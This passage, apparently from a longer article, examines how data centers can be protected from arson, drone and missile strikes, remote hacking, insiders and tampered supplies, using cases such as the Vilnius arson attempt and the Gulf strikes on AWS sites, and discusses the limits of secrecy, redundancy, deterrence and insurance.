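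A case in Lithuania is closer to the kind of attack that obscurity is supposed to prevent. Reports emerged on October 18 of an attempted arson at a data center in Vilnius, along with claims that Russia had commissioned it. CEOBS thinks the more likely target was equipment for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. If both the claim and that guess are right, keeping the equipment secret might have protected the building better than removing its sign.

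The Vilnius case also blurs the distinction between a lone attacker and a hostile state. A person with a grudge has to find the building, and may give up. But a state that hires someone to start a fire can supply the address, so the attacker doesn't have to search for it. Secrecy then helps only if the state's intelligence service can't find the building, even when the attacker is an amateur.

### Attacks that don't need an address

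Hackers can steal or destroy data without knowing where it is. In November 2026, sources told Reuters that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform (Ma, 2026, *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks*). In 2024, Ukrainian hackers and Ukraine's security service took down OwenCloud, a Russian data center, and destroyed 300 terabytes of data, according to an article in War on the Rocks. They attacked remotely, so leaving the building unmarked would not have stopped them.

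An operator keeps its list of sites on computers, so a remote intruder who gains access to the list learns every address on it. Keeping the locations secret therefore depends partly on the same passwords and access controls that protect customers' data.

An insider already knows the address of at least one building and may have a badge that opens its doors. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, a data center industry association, more than half of the professionals surveyed ranked human threats as the biggest risk to their infrastructure, according to Skopenow (2026), a company that sells investigation software. The survey grouped insider and outsider threats together, so it doesn't show how many respondents had insiders in mind. Checks on staff, limits on each person's access, and cameras above the racks all help protect against insiders, while secrecy mainly limits how many other sites one employee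 could reveal.

A compromised supplier can get tampered equipment into a data center without knowing the building's location. If someone tampers with a server, a network switch or its software before delivery, the operator brings it past the guards and installs it. Hiding the address from the supplier may keep it from targeting a particular site, but a fault planted in every unit of a popular product will reach the operator's data centers wherever they are. To defend against this, operators have to inspect the equipment, verify its software and restrict what it can connect to.

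### What protects a site once attackers know where it is

Fences, guards and locked doors are still useful after a data center's address is known. If Pendley had reached Ashburn with a working device, he would have had to get it past them. But they do almost nothing against air attacks. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) describes the Gulf sites as protected against intruders but not against drones and missiles. Philip Wray, head of property at the insurer MSIG USA, told CNN that data centers are effectively giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and that operators can't do much to harden them against bombs.

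Putting the servers underground would help, and the UAE is considering it, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. But the March strikes did part of their damage by cutting power, and an underground hall still needs electricity from outside and a way to release its heat. An attacker who can't reach the servers could still shut them down by hitting the substation or the cooling equipment.

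Air defense is largely a government's job, and it is easier to justify for a campus than for a rented hall. A single battery of interceptors might cover a $30 billion campus, but covering hundreds of small sites across a continent would be hopeless. Fortunately, the large campuses that are hardest to hide are also the most worth defending this way. The defense also has to cover infrastructure outside the fence. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, calls data centers that support AI a new class of strategic target and describes "megacampuses" with dedicated power and transmission lines, which an enemy could attack instead of the buildings.

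CSIS argues that the United States should deter attacks with a policy of protecting data as well as lives. The record so far is discouraging. The United States attacked an Iranian data center after Iran's first strikes, but Iran struck Amazon's site in Bahrain again in July. Russia and Ukraine also hit each other's data centers in turn. Deterrence may have prevented other attacks, perhaps including one on Stargate, but nobody can observe those.

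Spare capacity elsewhere did the most to limit the harm in the Gulf. The customers who fared worst had kept their data only in one of the UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region. AWS told them in September that it could not restore that data, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). AWS said most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still access. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) also reports that the damage forced customers to move their work to other regions.

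The losses exposed a weakness in having several zones close together. InfoQ reports that the damage in Bahrain affected more than one zone and exceeded what Amazon's services there were designed to withstand. Using several zones works well against accidents, which seldom affect two places at once. If two zones each had a 1% chance of a disabling fire in a given year, and the fires were independent, the chance of both having one that year would be 1 in 10,000. Attacks in a war are not independent, because an enemy that can hit one zone can usually send more drones to the next. A copy in another country is much safer, but laws that require some data to stay within national borders can prevent a bank or ministry from keeping one abroad.

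A company can also back up its customer records for a small fraction of what a data center costs, but an AI developer can't afford to keep a second gigawatt campus idle in case it loses the first. Yandex's supercomputers ran on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia can't easily replace because its access to American chips is limited. Losing the machines would set back the company's AI work even if every file had a backup abroad.

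Insurance can cover some of the damage, but its price is rising. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some insurers are unwilling to take on certain risks and that some clients are reconsidering whether to build at all. If a site would be within reach of an enemy's drones, building in another country may protect the investment better than anything the operator can do after construction begins.
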